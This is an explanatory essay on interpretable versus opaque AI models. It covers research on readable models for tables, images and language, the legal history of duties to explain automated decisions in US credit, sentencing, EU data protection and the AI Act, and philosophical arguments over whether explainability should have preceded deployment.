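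A large and varied set probably contains at least one simple model. Suppose a developer could try 100 very different simple models, each with a 5 per cent chance of belonging to the set. The chance that at least one belongs is 1 − 0.95¹⁰⁰, or more than 99 per cent. If the set were so small that each model had only a 0.1 per cent chance, that would fall to about 10 per cent. Real models resemble one another, so the true chances would probably be lower, but they would still be much higher for the larger set.

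Nobody can list every member of the set, so Rudin treats similar results from very different algorithms on the same data as a sign that it is large. The ten-way tie in Broward County is one example. Another comes from a 2018 contest in which the credit-scoring company FICO told entrants to build an opaque model of loan defaults and then explain it. Rudin reports that interpretable models did just as well as opaque ones on FICO's data. Her team entered an interpretable model and won a prize.

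The argument makes it likely, but not certain, that a simple, accurate model exists. A set of models can be huge without being varied, since reordering a network's neurons gives countless copies that compute the same thing. A simple, accurate model may also exist but be very hard to find, which is why CORELS needs such an elaborate search. The argument is weaker with more data, because small differences between models are then easier to detect. A difference of half a percentage point is too small to detect with 692 defendants, but a lender that decides a million applications a year would notice 5,000 extra mistakes.

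When a Rashomon set is large, two of its models can be equally accurate overall but disagree about the refused applicant, so one lender might refuse her while another accepts her. Her lender could not then say that accuracy required the refusal, but it would be free to choose the model it could explain to her.

### Newer models for tables

Most of this evidence dates from before 2020, and opaque models have improved since. TabPFN is a neural network trained in advance on millions of artificial tables. It can fill in missing outcomes in a new table within seconds, without further training. Its developers reported in *Nature* in 2025 that it beat carefully tuned tree-based methods on tables of up to 10,000 rows, about the size of the Broward County and pneumonia data. A readable model that tied with random forests in 2015 might not tie with TabPFN or later large pretrained models for tables.

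No model can use information that is not in the table. If two defendants have the same age, sex and record, and only one of them reoffends, every model gets one of the two wrong. Better models therefore have little to gain where the recorded facts barely predict the outcome, as in Broward County, and more to gain where the data are detailed and predict it well. A lender can find out which case applies by testing an interpretable model and TabPFN on the same past loans. Rudin's proposal to ban opaque models wherever an interpretable one performs equally well would require someone to make that comparison each time, using current opaque models.

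Readable models for tables have meanwhile proved themselves in use. Rudin's slides describe 2HELPS2B, a score for estimating the risk of seizures in very ill patients. An algorithm chose six warning signs and gave them one or two points each, under the restriction that the points had to be small whole numbers. The published risks fit a simple formula:

risk = 1 / (1 + e^(3 − score))

A patient who scores three points has a 50 per cent risk, and one who scores four has a 73 per cent risk. Rudin states that the score is as accurate as opaque models, and reports that it cut the time patients spent on brain monitoring by 63.6 per cent. A doctor can add it up at the bedside and adjust the result for something the score leaves out. Rudin concedes that interpretable models take more computation and more expert time to build, and that many organisations have nobody trained to build them.

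### Images

A single pixel means little on its own, so a short list of rules about pixels would be neither accurate nor readable. For images, researchers have instead tried to make part of a neural network readable.

A prototype network compares parts of a new picture with parts of pictures it has seen in training. To identify a clay-coloured sparrow, it might find that the head, throat and feathers resemble those of typical sparrows of that species, and add up the evidence:

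score for the species = w₁ × (similarity of head) + w₂ × (similarity of throat) + …

The network picks the species with the highest score. The similarities are part of the calculation, so a list of them accurately describes its last step, which a saliency map may not do. Rudin, who helped to develop these networks, reports that they are about as accurate as the networks they were adapted from, though harder to train. But an ordinary neural network still computes the similarities, so a birdwatcher can see that the network matched two throats but not why it matched them.

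Concept whitening, another method from Rudin's group, changes one layer of a network so that each concept on a chosen list has its own direction. Developers have to supply example pictures of every concept, and they can convert an existing network with one extra pass through the training data. According to Rudin's slides, its accuracy is on a par with that of standard networks, but its labels can be misleading. Early layers deal in colour and texture, and in one of them a picture lay mainly along the "bed" direction because it had warm colours, not because the network had recognised a bed.

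The image networks reported to match black-box models in accuracy are less interpretable than a three-rule list, because a person can work through every step of the list but only one layer of the networks.

### Language

OpenAI has in effect plotted DARPA's chart for language models from experimental data. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) trained small models on Python code while forcing almost all of the weights to be zero. After every training step, they kept the largest weights in each part of the network and set the rest to zero. In the sparsest models, about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero. A neuron with few connections is less able to mix unrelated concepts, and a person has fewer connections to trace.

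Gao and colleagues then gave the models 20 simple tasks, such as choosing the right quotation mark to end a piece of text. For each task, they looked for the smallest part of the network that could still do it with everything else frozen at its average activity. These circuits were about 16 times smaller than the ones in an ordinary model that predicted text equally well. In the circuit for quotation marks, which had nine connections, one neuron detected that a quotation had opened, another recorded whether the mark was single or double, and a later step copied that record to the end of the text.

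Another circuit counts how deeply lists are nested inside one another. It does so by averaging a signal for opening brackets over all the text so far, roughly

signal = (opening brackets) / (length of the text)

Two brackets in ten tokens give an average of 0.2, but two brackets in 100 tokens give only 0.02. Gao and colleagues therefore predicted that the model would close a long nested list as if it were a simple one, and it did. Long lists caused the same error in ordinary models of similar ability. Reading the circuit had shown the researchers a fault to look for in models nobody can read.

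When Gao and colleagues made a model of a given size sparser, its circuits became smaller but it predicted text less well, a trade-off that DARPA had only sketched. A larger model with the same number of nonzero weights had smaller circuits and predicted text better, so developers can recover some of the lost ability by making the model larger. However, sparse models take 100 to 1,000 times as much computation to train and run as ordinary models of comparable ability, and Gao and colleagues do not expect them ever to match the best models. The team had trouble keeping models interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights, whereas the largest ordinary models have many billions. Even in the small models, each of the three circuits that the team studied closely took about a day of a researcher's time, and the team had chosen those three because they looked simple.

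Later work has made such models easier to read, but not more efficient. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) found that a substantial fraction of the nonzero weights in one of OpenAI's sparse models had a meaning that researchers could state and test, a far larger fraction than in ordinary models. Gao and colleagues also trained a sparse model alongside an ordinary one, with connections that translate between the two. By changing the sparse model's record of which quotation mark had opened the text, they made the ordinary model more likely to output the other mark. If this works on a larger scale, developers could keep using the more efficient ordinary model and study the sparse one, but they would again have to show that the explanation was faithful to the model in use.

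A lender can avoid most of this loss of accuracy by using a language model only to read documents and making the decision with a points-based scorecard.

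## Were opaque systems deployed before anyone had to explain them?

American criminal courts began using opaque systems before anyone had to explain them, and general-purpose chatbots were also released before any such requirement. American consumer lenders, however, have had to give refused applicants their reasons since the 1970s, long before they had complex machine-learning models. Europe falls in between, because a 1995 directive gave people a right to know the logic of automated decisions about them, but the EU's highest court did not settle what that right meant until 2025.

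Almost all of these duties concern explainability. They require an organisation to explain a decision to the person it affects, but allow it to use a model that nobody can understand, as long as it can still give a true explanation.

### A program that could cite its rules

Some of the earliest AI systems for advising professionals were not black boxes at all. MYCIN, which researchers at Stanford built in the 1970s, recommended antibiotics for patients with blood infections or meningitis. As Davis, Buchanan and Shortliffe (1975), in *Production Rules as a Representation for a Knowledge-Based Consultation Program*, explained, it held its medical knowledge as production rules, which are if-then statements. One rule ran roughly as follows: if bacteria have infected the blood, the sample came from a normally sterile part of the body, and the bacteria probably entered through the gut, then there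 is evidence of strength 0.7 that they are *Bacteroides*. When a second rule pointed to the same bacteria, MYCIN combined the two strengths:

combined = c₁ + c₂ × (1 − c₁)

A second rule of strength 0.4 would therefore raise 0.7 to 0.82.

A doctor could ask MYCIN how it had reached a conclusion, and it would list the rules that led there. If MYCIN asked for a test result, the doctor could ask why, and it would show the rule that needed the result. These explanations were faithful because the program retrieved the rules it had used. No law required them. Scott, Clancey and colleagues gave a practical motive in *Methods for Generating Explanations*: both experts and non-experts are more likely to accept a program that can explain its actions.

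However, when the researchers tried to use MYCIN to teach students, they noticed a gap in its explanations. One rule excluded the antibiotic tetracycline for children under eight because the drug stains developing teeth. MYCIN could show the rule but not the reason, which nobody had put into the program. A student who knew only the rule could not tell when a doctor might sensibly break it.

MYCIN never went into routine use, so hospitals did not replace an explainable system with an opaque one. In 1998 the US Food and Drug Administration approved opaque software that marked suspicious areas on mammograms, based on evidence that it was safe and effective. Since 2016, American law has exempted some advisory software from regulation as a medical device if a doctor can independently review the basis for its recommendations. The exemption doesn't cover software that analyses medical images. It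 gives developers a reason to make some products explainable, but it doesn't require anyone to explain a diagnosis.

### American lenders

Lenders used credit scores before the law required them to explain their decisions. According to Marketplace's *The history of credit score algorithms*, scoring formulas existed as early as the 1950s, and FICO, founded in 1956, designed them for individual lenders. FICO released its first "universal" score, which any lender could buy, in 1989. Congress passed the Equal Credit Opportunity Act in 1974 and amended it in 1976 to require lenders to give reasons. For about two decades, lenders could refuse people based on a score without saying why. The early formulas were mostly simple tables of points, but applicants could not follow them because lenders kept them secret.

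Congress had several aims in requiring lenders to explain why they refused credit. The federal Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's 2022 circular, *Adverse action notification requirements in connection with credit decisions*, lists them, drawing on a 1976 Senate report and later court rulings. Lenders who know they must explain themselves are less likely to discriminate. A refused applicant can learn how to improve her standing, or correct a mistake if the lender relied on wrong information. The Senate also expected more competition between lenders.

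Regulation B, which implements the Act, generally gives a lender 30 days from a completed application to notify the applicant of its decision. If the lender refuses her, it must either give specific reasons or tell her that she can ask for them. The CFPB's *§ 1002.9 Notifications* does not accept failure to reach the required score as a specific reason. The official commentary, the CFPB's *Comment for 1002.9*, adds that the reasons must accurately describe the factors the lender scored and include every principal factor behind the refusal. If the age of her car was one of those factors, the lender must say so, even though she may not see what her car has to do with repaying a loan.

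The law requires the lender's explanation to be faithful, but the lender does not have to say how or why a factor counted. It can write "length of residence" without adding that the applicant's was too short. For the refused applicant with a large debt and a record of missed payments, a letter naming those two factors would be enough. It would not have to tell her that clearing the missed payments alone would have got her the loan.

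The commentary also describes two ways to pick the principal reasons. The lender can look for the factors on which the applicant fell furthest below people who only just passed, or furthest below all applicants. Suppose its scorecard has three factors and a pass mark of 170 points:

| Factor | Refused applicant | Average of those who just passed | Average of all applicants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payment record | 40 | 75 | 75 |
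| Debt | 30 | 50 | 75 |
| Length of residence | 45 | 50 | 55 |
| Total | 115 | 175 | 205 |

Under the first method, her payment record is the main reason, because she is 35 points behind on it and only 20 behind on debt. Under the second, the main reason is her debt, because she is 45 points behind on it, and either answer complies. Data scientists face a similar choice when SHAP and LIME give conflicting results, and regulators had accepted that kind of choice for scorecards.

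Both methods require the separate points that a scorecard assigns to each factor, and a neural network has no such points. The commentary allows any other method that gives substantially similar results, so a lender with a neural network can use attributions, but it must then know that they are right. A footnote in the 2022 circular says that lenders must be able to validate post-hoc explanations, and that this may be impossible with less interpretable models. The circular's main point was that a lender's failure to understand its own model is no defence. A second circular (CFPB, 2023) said that lenders using complex models could not simply tick the closest reason on a sample form if the listed reasons were inaccurate.

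The CFPB withdrew both circulars on 12 May 2025, along with dozens of other documents, according to its *Withdrawn Guidance*. The duty still applies, because it comes from the Act and Regulation B, which the circulars only interpreted. Lenders no longer have an explicit statement that using an opaque system does not excuse them from the duty, and they may fear enforcement less.

The bureau changed other parts of Regulation B in April 2026. According to National Law Review's *CFPB Final Rule Revises ECOA Framework, Narrows Disparate Impact and Discouragement Standards*, the main changes include dropping liability for disparate impact, which is when a neutral-looking policy puts a protected group at a disadvantage. The duty to give reasons is not among the main changes. Keeping that duty while dropping disparate-impact liability is odd, because one applicant's letter rarely shows how a model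 treats a whole group.

American lending is thus the clearest counterexample to the claim that opaque AI was deployed before anyone had to explain it, because lenders already had a legal duty to explain refusals when they adopted complex models. Whether they have met that duty is less clear, since a refused applicant cannot check the stated reasons against the model.

### Sentencing by a secret score

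COMPAS, a risk score calculated by a secret method, dates from 1998, and Wisconsin's prison department began using it across the state in 2012. In 2013, an American who was refused a store card had a right to the main reasons, but defendants labelled high risk generally had no comparable right to an explanation of their scores. That year, Wisconsin prosecutors charged Eric Loomis with driving the car in a drive-by shooting. He denied involvement but pleaded guilty to two lesser offences. A report prepared for his sentencing included COMPAS scores that put him at high risk of reoffending, and the judge mentioned them when sentencing him to six years in prison.

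In *State v. Loomis*, Eric Loomis argued that the use of risk scores in his sentencing violated his right to due process because the company that produced them kept the calculation secret, so he could not challenge its accuracy. The Wisconsin Supreme Court ruled against him in July 2016. It reasoned that the scores rested on public records and his own answers, which he could check, and that the judge would have given the same sentence without them. The US Supreme Court declined to hear the case in 2017.

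The Wisconsin court restricted how judges use the COMPAS score. They may not rely on it to decide whether to imprison someone or for how long, and they must explain which other factors independently support the sentence. Any report that contains a score must carry written warnings, including one that the company's secrecy prevents anyone from learning how much each factor counts toward the score.

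Checking the answers would have let Loomis catch a typing error, but it would not have told him how much his age counted or whether the company applied its formula correctly. A court could have demanded that information without any advance in research, because COMPAS appears to be a fairly simple weighted sum. Idaho's legislature did demand it in 2019 for scores used before trial. Its law opens the data and records behind these tools to public inspection, lets defendants review how their own score was calculated, and bars developers from claiming trade secrets to prevent this.

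Courts are therefore an example of deployment coming before explanation, but COMPAS is a poor example of technology that nobody understood, because the company understood its formula and chose not to publish it.

### The Pentagon's research programme

The lack of explanations for neural networks was a scientific problem as well as a legal one. Neural networks began to dominate image recognition in 2012, and by the end of 2016 technology companies were using them to transcribe speech, sort photographs and translate text. DARPA called for research on explainable AI in August 2016, and its teams started work in 2017 and finished in 2021.

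DARPA's programme aimed to produce models that were easier to explain and still highly accurate, and to help users understand the models, trust them to the right degree and manage them. The users it had in mind were intelligence analysts, who must decide which of a system's findings to pursue, and people who send autonomous vehicles on missions. Eleven teams built systems, and another studied the psychology of explanation.

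DARPA funded work on both explainability and interpretability. Some teams altered neural networks to learn features with recognisable meanings, or built models with a more readable structure. Others treated the model as a black box and fitted a simpler model to its behaviour, as LIME does.

The programme's managers reported in 2021 that users preferred systems that explained their decisions. Explanations improved people's performance only if the task was hard enough for them to need help. They could get in the way when people already had too much to think about. Different users needed different explanations, and no single method suited them all. The managers also found that training a model to explain itself sometimes made it more accurate, contrary to the chart.

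The programme's managers also concluded that explanations were more helpful when the AI was wrong. That is more optimistic than the results of Bansal and colleagues, whose participants accepted more bad advice on beer reviews when it came with reasons. Different tasks may partly explain the difference, and the managers were also summarising their own programme.

DARPA's explainability program produced a collection of free software and many published methods, but it did not require anyone to use them. By the time the program ended, neural networks were in products with billions of users.

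### A European right that took decades to define

France's 1978 data protection law entitled people to know and contest the reasoning behind automated processing when an organisation used the results against them. The EU's 1995 Data Protection Directive took up the idea, giving people a right to know the logic involved in automated decisions about them. Both laws predate modern neural networks by many years, but neither specified how much an organisation had to reveal.

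The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) replaced the directive in May 2018. Article 22 restricts fully automated decisions that have legal or similarly serious effects on someone. A company may make such decisions if a contract requires them, the law authorises them or the person has explicitly consented. In the contract and consent cases, the person can demand human intervention, give their side and contest the result. Article 15 lets them ask for "meaningful information about the logic involved".

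Bryce Goodman and Seth Flaxman wrote in 2016 that this amounted to a right to an explanation of one's own case. Wachter and Mittelstadt, who later proposed counterfactual explanations, wrote a reply with Luciano Floridi in 2017 arguing that it did not. They noted that the GDPR mentions an explanation of a decision already reached only in a recital, a part of the introductory text that is not binding. The European Parliament had proposed putting it in the articles, but the final text did not. They also noted that Article 15 uses the same words as two articles about what a company must tell people when it collects their data. There is no decision to explain at that stage, so the words seemed to mean a general description of how the system works.

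Andrew Selbst and Julia Powles answered that information is "meaningful" only if the person receiving it can use it. That person has a right to contest the decision, and can hardly do so without knowing what it was based on. The dispute mattered to companies because a lender could send every applicant the same page about the kinds of data it uses under the narrow reading, but would have to look at each applicant's file under the broad one.

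The Court of Justice, the EU's highest court, first had to decide who must provide the information. A German woman who had been refused a loan asked SCHUFA, the credit bureau, how it had calculated her score. SCHUFA told her the score and outlined the method, but kept the weights secret. It also argued that it only supplied scores and that lenders made the decisions. If that were right, she could not have got the information, because only the lender had a duty to provide it and the lender didn't have it. The court ruled in December 2023 that producing the score is itself an automated decision when the lender "draws strongly" on it.

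An Austrian mobile operator refused a customer a contract worth €10 a month because Dun & Bradstreet Austria's automated assessment put her credit standing too low. In February 2025, the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled on what explanation she could demand. According to its press release on case C-203/22, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), Dun & Bradstreet Austria had to describe the procedure and principles it had actually applied, in a way that let her understand which of her personal data it had used and how. Handing over the algorithm would not be enough, because that is neither concise nor intelligible. The court suggested that a company might tell the person how far different data would have changed the result.

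This is close to the broad reading. The explanation must be faithful to what the company actually did, and the customer must be able to use it to challenge the decision. The court suggested what amounts to a counterfactual explanation but did not require one. The customer has no right to see the whole formula. If a company claims that an explanation would reveal trade secrets, it must give the information to a regulator or court, which decides how much the customer may see. National law cannot automatically deny her access in such cases.

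The refused loan applicant would receive different letters under American and European rules. "Missed payments; amount of debt" would satisfy Regulation B if those were the principal factors, but it would probably fall short in Europe because it doesn't explain how the lender used them. The Court of Justice recommended sentences like "Without the missed payments, we would have approved your loan." That sentence alone might not satisfy Regulation B, because it may leave out other principal reasons. A lender with customers in both the United States and Europe would do best to send both sentences.

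Neither court ruling required an interpretable model, but together they helped push SCHUFA to introduce one in March 2026, more than 30 years after the 1995 directive. The model is a public table of twelve criteria.

### The AI Act and its postponement

The EU's AI Act, which entered into force on 1 August 2024, applies its main duties to systems it classes as high-risk. Annex III lists stand-alone uses in this class, such as assessing people's creditworthiness or screening job applicants.

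Article 13 of the EU AI Act protects deployers, the organisations that use an AI system. It requires developers to make high-risk systems transparent enough for deployers to interpret the output and use it properly, and to supply instructions. "Interpret" here is closer to NIST's sense of interpretability, which is knowing what an output means in context, and the article does not require a model whose calculations people can follow.

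Article 86 of the EU AI Act lets a person affected by a decision ask the deployer for a clear and meaningful explanation of the system's role in the decision and of the decision's main elements. Unlike Article 22 of the GDPR, it covers decisions that a human makes with a system's help, so a lender could not avoid it by having a loan officer sign each refusal. It applies only where other EU law does not already provide the same right.

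Most of the high-risk rules were supposed to start on 2 August 2026, but an amending law that came into force on 27 July postponed them. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) attributes the postponement to delays in writing technical standards and setting up national authorities. The rules for the uses in Annex III now start on 2 December 2027, and those for AI in regulated products such as medical devices start on 2 August 2028.

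The amendment postpones Article 13 but not Article 86, which gives people a right to an explanation. It delays only Sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III, whereas Article 86 is in Chapter IX, and no other part of the amendment changes it. The right has therefore formally applied since 2 August 2026, the Act's general starting date, which the amendment did not change, as the Future of Privacy Forum's *EU AI Act Implementation Timeline* confirms.

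The Article 86 right to an explanation may apply to almost nothing in practice. It covers only high-risk systems, and the article that classifies systems as high-risk has been postponed. Article 111 also exempts high-risk systems already on the market before the postponed rules start, unless their design changes significantly afterwards. Read literally, this means a lender that installed a scoring model in 2025 and doesn't significantly change its design might never owe anyone an explanation under Article 86. Systems meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. Courts could read these provisions more generously, but until they do, a refused borrower is safer relying on the GDPR.

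The exemption for existing systems does more than the 16-month delay to let deployment come before explanation requirements. It gives developers a reason to put opaque systems on the market before December 2027 and lets deployers keep using them afterwards.

### General-purpose chatbots

OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, before the AI Act was law. The Act's rules for developers of general-purpose models began to apply in August 2025, and enforcement began a year later, according to Reed Smith's *EU AI Act next level applies as of 2 August 2026*. Developers must document their models, give information to companies that build on them and publish a summary of the training data. Those with the most powerful models must also assess and reduce serious risks.

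People who use a chatbot have a right to know that they are dealing with a machine, unless it is obvious. The 2026 amendment did not postpone this requirement, according to *Digital omnibus on artificial intelligence* by AKOS, the Slovenian regulator. Developers must also mark synthetic text and images so that software can detect them, and those with systems already on the market had until 2 December 2026 to comply. Neither rule obliges a developer to explain why a chatbot gave a particular answer. Someone who asks a chatbot whether she can afford a loan can find out that it is a machine, and perhaps roughly what it was trained on, but she has no general right to know what led to its advice.

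She has more rights if a lender uses the same chatbot to decide on her application. American credit law requires lenders to give reasons whatever technology they use, and the GDPR covers any fully automated decision. A company that adapts a general-purpose system for a high-risk use will also take on the developer's duties under the AI Act once the postponed rules start. Because the law attaches these duties to the decision rather than the model, companies can deploy a chatbot widely and owe hardly anyone an explanation.

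American bank regulators have left generative AI out of their main guidance on models. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), which it issued with two other agencies on 17 April, replaces guidance from 2011. A footnote excludes generative and agentic AI, meaning systems that produce content or act on their own, because they are "novel and rapidly evolving". The guidance still covers other AI models, such as a neural network that only estimates the risk of default. Banks are to work out their own suitable controls for the excluded systems.

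The exclusion doesn't affect the letters that banks owe to customers, because the guidance is about protecting banks from faulty models. It mentions interpretability only as one possible way to check that a model is sound. The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), the accompanying bulletin from the regulator of national banks, states that the guidance sets no enforceable standards and that banks will not face criticism merely for departing from it. It also announces a plan to ask for information on banks' use of AI, including generative AI. For now, a bank that replaces its scoring network with a language model gets less official advice about a system that is harder to explain, but still owes a refused applicant the same reasons.

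The dates below give the order of events for each use:

| Use | Deployment | Duty to explain a decision | Which came first |
|---|---|---|---|
| US consumer credit | Scorecards from the 1950s, complex machine learning much later | Principal reasons since 1976 | Scorecards, then the duty, then machine learning |
| US mammogram software | 1998 | None for individual results | Deployment |
| US sentencing | COMPAS across Wisconsin from 2012 | None for the score in Wisconsin, only warnings since 2016 | Deployment |
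| Credit scoring in the EU | 1990s in Germany | Undefined right from 1995, defined in 2025 | An undefined duty at about the same time, a clear one decades later |
| General-purpose chatbots | 2022 | None for ordinary answers | Deployment |

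## Should explainability have been required first?

Before using a secret risk score, courts should probably have insisted on one that people could read, because simple alternatives were available and about as accurate. The same demand is much harder to defend for medical imaging and general-purpose chatbots, where nobody had a proven interpretable system that could do the job. Some people who think explanation should have come first want explainability, so that a refused applicant gets reasons she can use, while others want interpretability, so that people can follow the model itself.

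### The argument

Put together from several writers, the argument has three premises:

1. Organisations owe people reasons for decisions that seriously affect them.
2. Workable alternatives to opaque systems existed, or developers would have produced them if someone had insisted.
3. Opacity becomes harder to undo once institutions depend on it.

If all of this is true, institutions should have demanded explanations or interpretable models before they deployed opaque systems. The order matters because of the premise about entrenchment. Without entrenchment, a lender could install an opaque model now and add explanations later at no extra cost.

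*Accuracy is not all you need!* (Buijsman, 2026) surveys several grounds philosophers have given for the duty to give reasons. Kate Vredenburgh argues that people need reasons so that they can plan their lives under a system of rules and hold someone to account when the system treats them unfairly. Seth Lazar argues that AI gives some people power over others, and that in a democracy the powerful have to justify how they use it. On both views, the lender would owe the applicant an explanation even if its opaque model never made a mistake.

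### Three different rules

The conclusion could mean any of these rules:

- Universal rule: nobody may deploy an AI system that cannot explain its outputs.
- Equal-performance rule: nobody may deploy an opaque model where an interpretable one performs equally well.
- High-stakes rule: anyone who uses AI for decisions that could seriously harm people must have either a good explanation or an interpretable model. Other uses are unrestricted.

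The rule that all AI must be explainable is partly a reconstruction. *A Misdirected Principle with a Catch* (Robbins, 2019) collects similar statements. The writer James Bridle proposed that every intelligent machine must be able to explain itself to humans, and Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, called in 2016 for "intelligible machines". But Robbins doubts that the people who wrote such principles meant them to cover all AI. Some are explicitly narrower. Luciano Floridi and colleagues, for example, asked for explanations of "socially significant decisions".

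The journalist Nicolas Kayser-Bril supports the equal-performance rule. In an article quoted in Guillaud's *Interprétable plutôt qu'explicable* (2026), he writes that legislators could require operators of automated systems to use interpretable models, at least where these perform as well as black boxes. Rudin had proposed this eight years earlier, but only for certain high-stakes decisions. Kayser-Bril also complains that some specialists have since given up trying to explain black boxes and now study users' psychology so they can redesign the boxes to inspire trust.

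The high-stakes rule is also a reconstruction, because it combines positions that differ in strictness. In October 2017 the AI Now Institute (2017), a research centre at New York University, called for an end to black box systems in core public institutions such as criminal justice. As a minimum, though, its *Let's begin by removing 'black box' algorithms from core public agencies* requires only that outsiders be able to audit, test and review the systems, which an agency could allow without explaining a single decision. Robbins is stricter and would not let anyone use opaque machine learning for a decision that requires an explanation, such as refusing a loan. Jessica Newman takes a position between the two in Brookings' *Explainability won't save AI*, suggesting that it may be better to do without deep learning for some high-stakes decisions.

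### Two possible mandates

Rudin made two proposals for lawmakers. The stronger one would forbid organisations to deploy a black box for certain high-stakes decisions if an interpretable model performs equally well. Selling a black box anyway could count as a form of false advertising. The weaker one would allow black boxes but make organisations report how accurate interpretable methods are on the same task. Sellers would at least have to try interpretable methods, and buyers could decide whether the black box's extra accuracy was worth its opacity.

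The stronger mandate needs a definition of "the same level". A regulator might ban the black box whenever

accuracy of the best interpretable model ≥ accuracy of the black box − ε

where ε is the loss of accuracy that the regulator will accept. If ε is zero, a seller can escape the ban with a tiny lead, and luck will often supply one. In the comparison of COMPAS with three-rule lists, each test group had about 692 defendants. With so few people, chance alone typically moves a measured accuracy of 66 per cent up or down by one or two points. Setting ε at two points would reduce the role of luck, but the regulator would then have to accept up to two extra mistakes in every 100 decisions for the sake of interpretability.

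The ban applies only if someone has already built an interpretable model, and a company that sells black boxes has little reason to build one. The weaker mandate helps by requiring the company to look for one, though it might not look very hard. Rudin expects fear of criticism to keep the company honest. Giving outsiders the data would be a stronger check. In FICO's 2018 contest, outside entrants showed that interpretable models could match opaque ones on FICO's loan data.

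Rudin admits that applying the stronger mandate too broadly could discourage companies from working on problems where machine learning would benefit society. She still favors legislation because she sees no other way to overcome the commercial appeal of secrecy. A company that charges for each prediction would lose its income if customers could do the calculation themselves. Kayser-Bril likewise observes that companies can sell a mysterious black box, but nobody will pay for a few conditions that anyone can apply in their head.

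The company that profits from a secret model also may not suffer the consequences of its mistakes. If a typing error in a complicated risk score keeps someone in prison for years, the company loses nothing. Rudin's other example is BreezoMeter, whose air-quality predictions Google used during the Californian wildfires of 2018. Its model rated the air as ideal for outdoor activities while people were finding ash on their cars. The US government's free air-quality index would have given them a reliable answer.

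Defenders of secrecy often argue that people would game a published score. Rudin replies that a well-designed credit score should improve only when the borrower becomes a better risk, so gaming it would be good for everyone. This is convincing when borrowers raise their scores by paying off debts, but less so for fraud detection, where thieves could use a published rule to avoid getting caught.

Rudin suggests replacing the lost profits by paying developers a lump sum for an interpretable model and releasing it to the public. Some companies may not need this payment. SCHUFA still sells its credit score after publishing the twelve criteria, presumably because lenders are paying for its records on 68 million people, which they cannot get from a table of points. Secrecy seems to matter most to companies like the owner of COMPAS, whose formulas are a large part of what they sell.

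### Should machines meet a higher standard than people?

*Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making* (Zerilli, Knott and colleagues, 2019) argues that critics expect more transparency from AI than people can provide. A loan officer may form a poor opinion of an applicant within seconds because she is badly dressed, and later sincerely give her debts as the reason. People normally justify their actions by citing beliefs and goals, without describing what happened in their brains, and Zerilli and colleagues think machines should explain decisions at the same level. They support some kind of right to an explanation but object to demands to see a machine's inner workings, so their argument counts against interpretability more than explainability.

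Hill, in *Against the Double Standard Argument in AI Ethics*, accepts that people are opaque but considers their opacity safer than that of AI systems. Human minds evolved slowly and work in similar ways, so we have a fair idea of how a loan officer's hidden prejudices will show. AI systems change fast, and developers train them on different data for different purposes, so they may discriminate in ways nobody has seen before. If such a system can also give respectable reasons, as people do, those reasons make the discrimination harder to notice.

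Hill relies on a general argument from evolution and gives no data on how consistent human decision-makers are. His worry also applies to some models more than others, since a new neural network has far more room for novel forms of discrimination than a table of twelve criteria. But demanding better evidence from machines is hardly a double standard, because that evidence is easier to get. A lender can rerun a model with one fact changed and see whether the decision changes. It cannot do this with a loan officer, who will remember the first file.

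Robbins objects to placing the duty to explain on the system, because he thinks the need for an explanation depends on the decision rather than on who or what made it. He expects his daughter to explain herself when she hits her brother but not when she suddenly starts dancing, and he thinks it would be absurd to require that children be able to explain everything they do. Similarly, in his view, a refused loan needs an explanation whether a person or a machine refused it, but a fraud alarm that locks a bank card until the customer confirms a payment does not.

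Robbins also describes software that listens to emergency calls for signs of cardiac arrest. It was right 93 per cent of the time, compared with 73 per cent for human operators, and was about 30 seconds faster. The universal rule would keep it out of use, which is a convincing objection to the rule. But the software may be less harmless than Robbins suggests. He argues that if it misses a cardiac arrest, the caller is no worse off than without it. That is true only if operators keep listening as carefully as before, and people who get advice from a machine often come to rely on it.

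Robbins argues that anyone able to judge a machine learning system's explanation must already know which considerations are acceptable, so a programmer could write those considerations into ordinary software instead of using machine learning. Robbins overlooks the difference between knowing which facts may count and knowing how much they should count. A lender can decide that debt and missed payments are fair grounds for refusal and still need thousands of past loans to work out how many points each deserves. Training an interpretable model on those loans is one way to work this out.

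Robbins thinks the explanation should go mainly to the professional who uses the system. An applicant who learns that her debt is too high for her income cannot tell whether the bank is right to refuse people at that level. But she may be the only person who can see that the debt on her file belongs to someone else, which is a good reason to tell her.

### Medicines that worked before anyone knew why

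The philosopher Alex John London argued in 2019 that doctors have never required an explanation of how a treatment works before using it. They prescribed aspirin for nearly a century before anyone knew how it relieves pain, and they still aren't sure why lithium stabilises mood. Persuasive explanations have also done harm. For many years surgeons treated breast cancer by removing as much tissue as possible, because a theory of the disease seemed to require it. Clinical trials eventually showed that the theory was wrong.

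London concludes that where the causes of disease are poorly understood, an accurate and well-tested system is better than an explainable one. He calls a blanket preference for simpler models "a lethal prejudice". He would limit each system to the tasks for which it has passed proper tests, much as regulators approve a drug for particular conditions.

London also disagrees with the usual lesson drawn from the pneumonia model that rated asthmatics as low-risk. Its predictions were correct for patients who got the usual intensive care, and it would have been dangerous only if a hospital had used it to decide who needed that care. He therefore wants developers to test a model on the exact decision it will support. That is sensible, but the researchers noticed the danger because one of their models consisted of rules they could read.

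The comparison with medicines doesn't justify the way institutions adopted opaque AI. Drug companies have to run trials before they can sell a new drug, even if no one knows how it works. The AI Now Institute used the same comparison to complain that AI systems were entering courts, schools and hospitals without such trials. London and his opponents largely agree that these systems should have had to meet some requirement before being adopted, but they disagree about whether it should have been an explanation or a test.

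Outcome tests also have limits, because nobody can test every case. Even a black-and-white image of 10 by 10 pixels can take 2¹⁰⁰ forms, or about 10³⁰. *Explaining AI through mechanistic interpretability* (Kästner and Crook, 2024) describes an error that nobody had foreseen from reliability tests. CLIP, a model that matches images with text, would classify an apple as a phone if someone stuck a label reading "phone" on it. Researchers later found neurons in CLIP that responded both to pictures of a thing and to its written name, which explained the error and made similar ones easy to predict.

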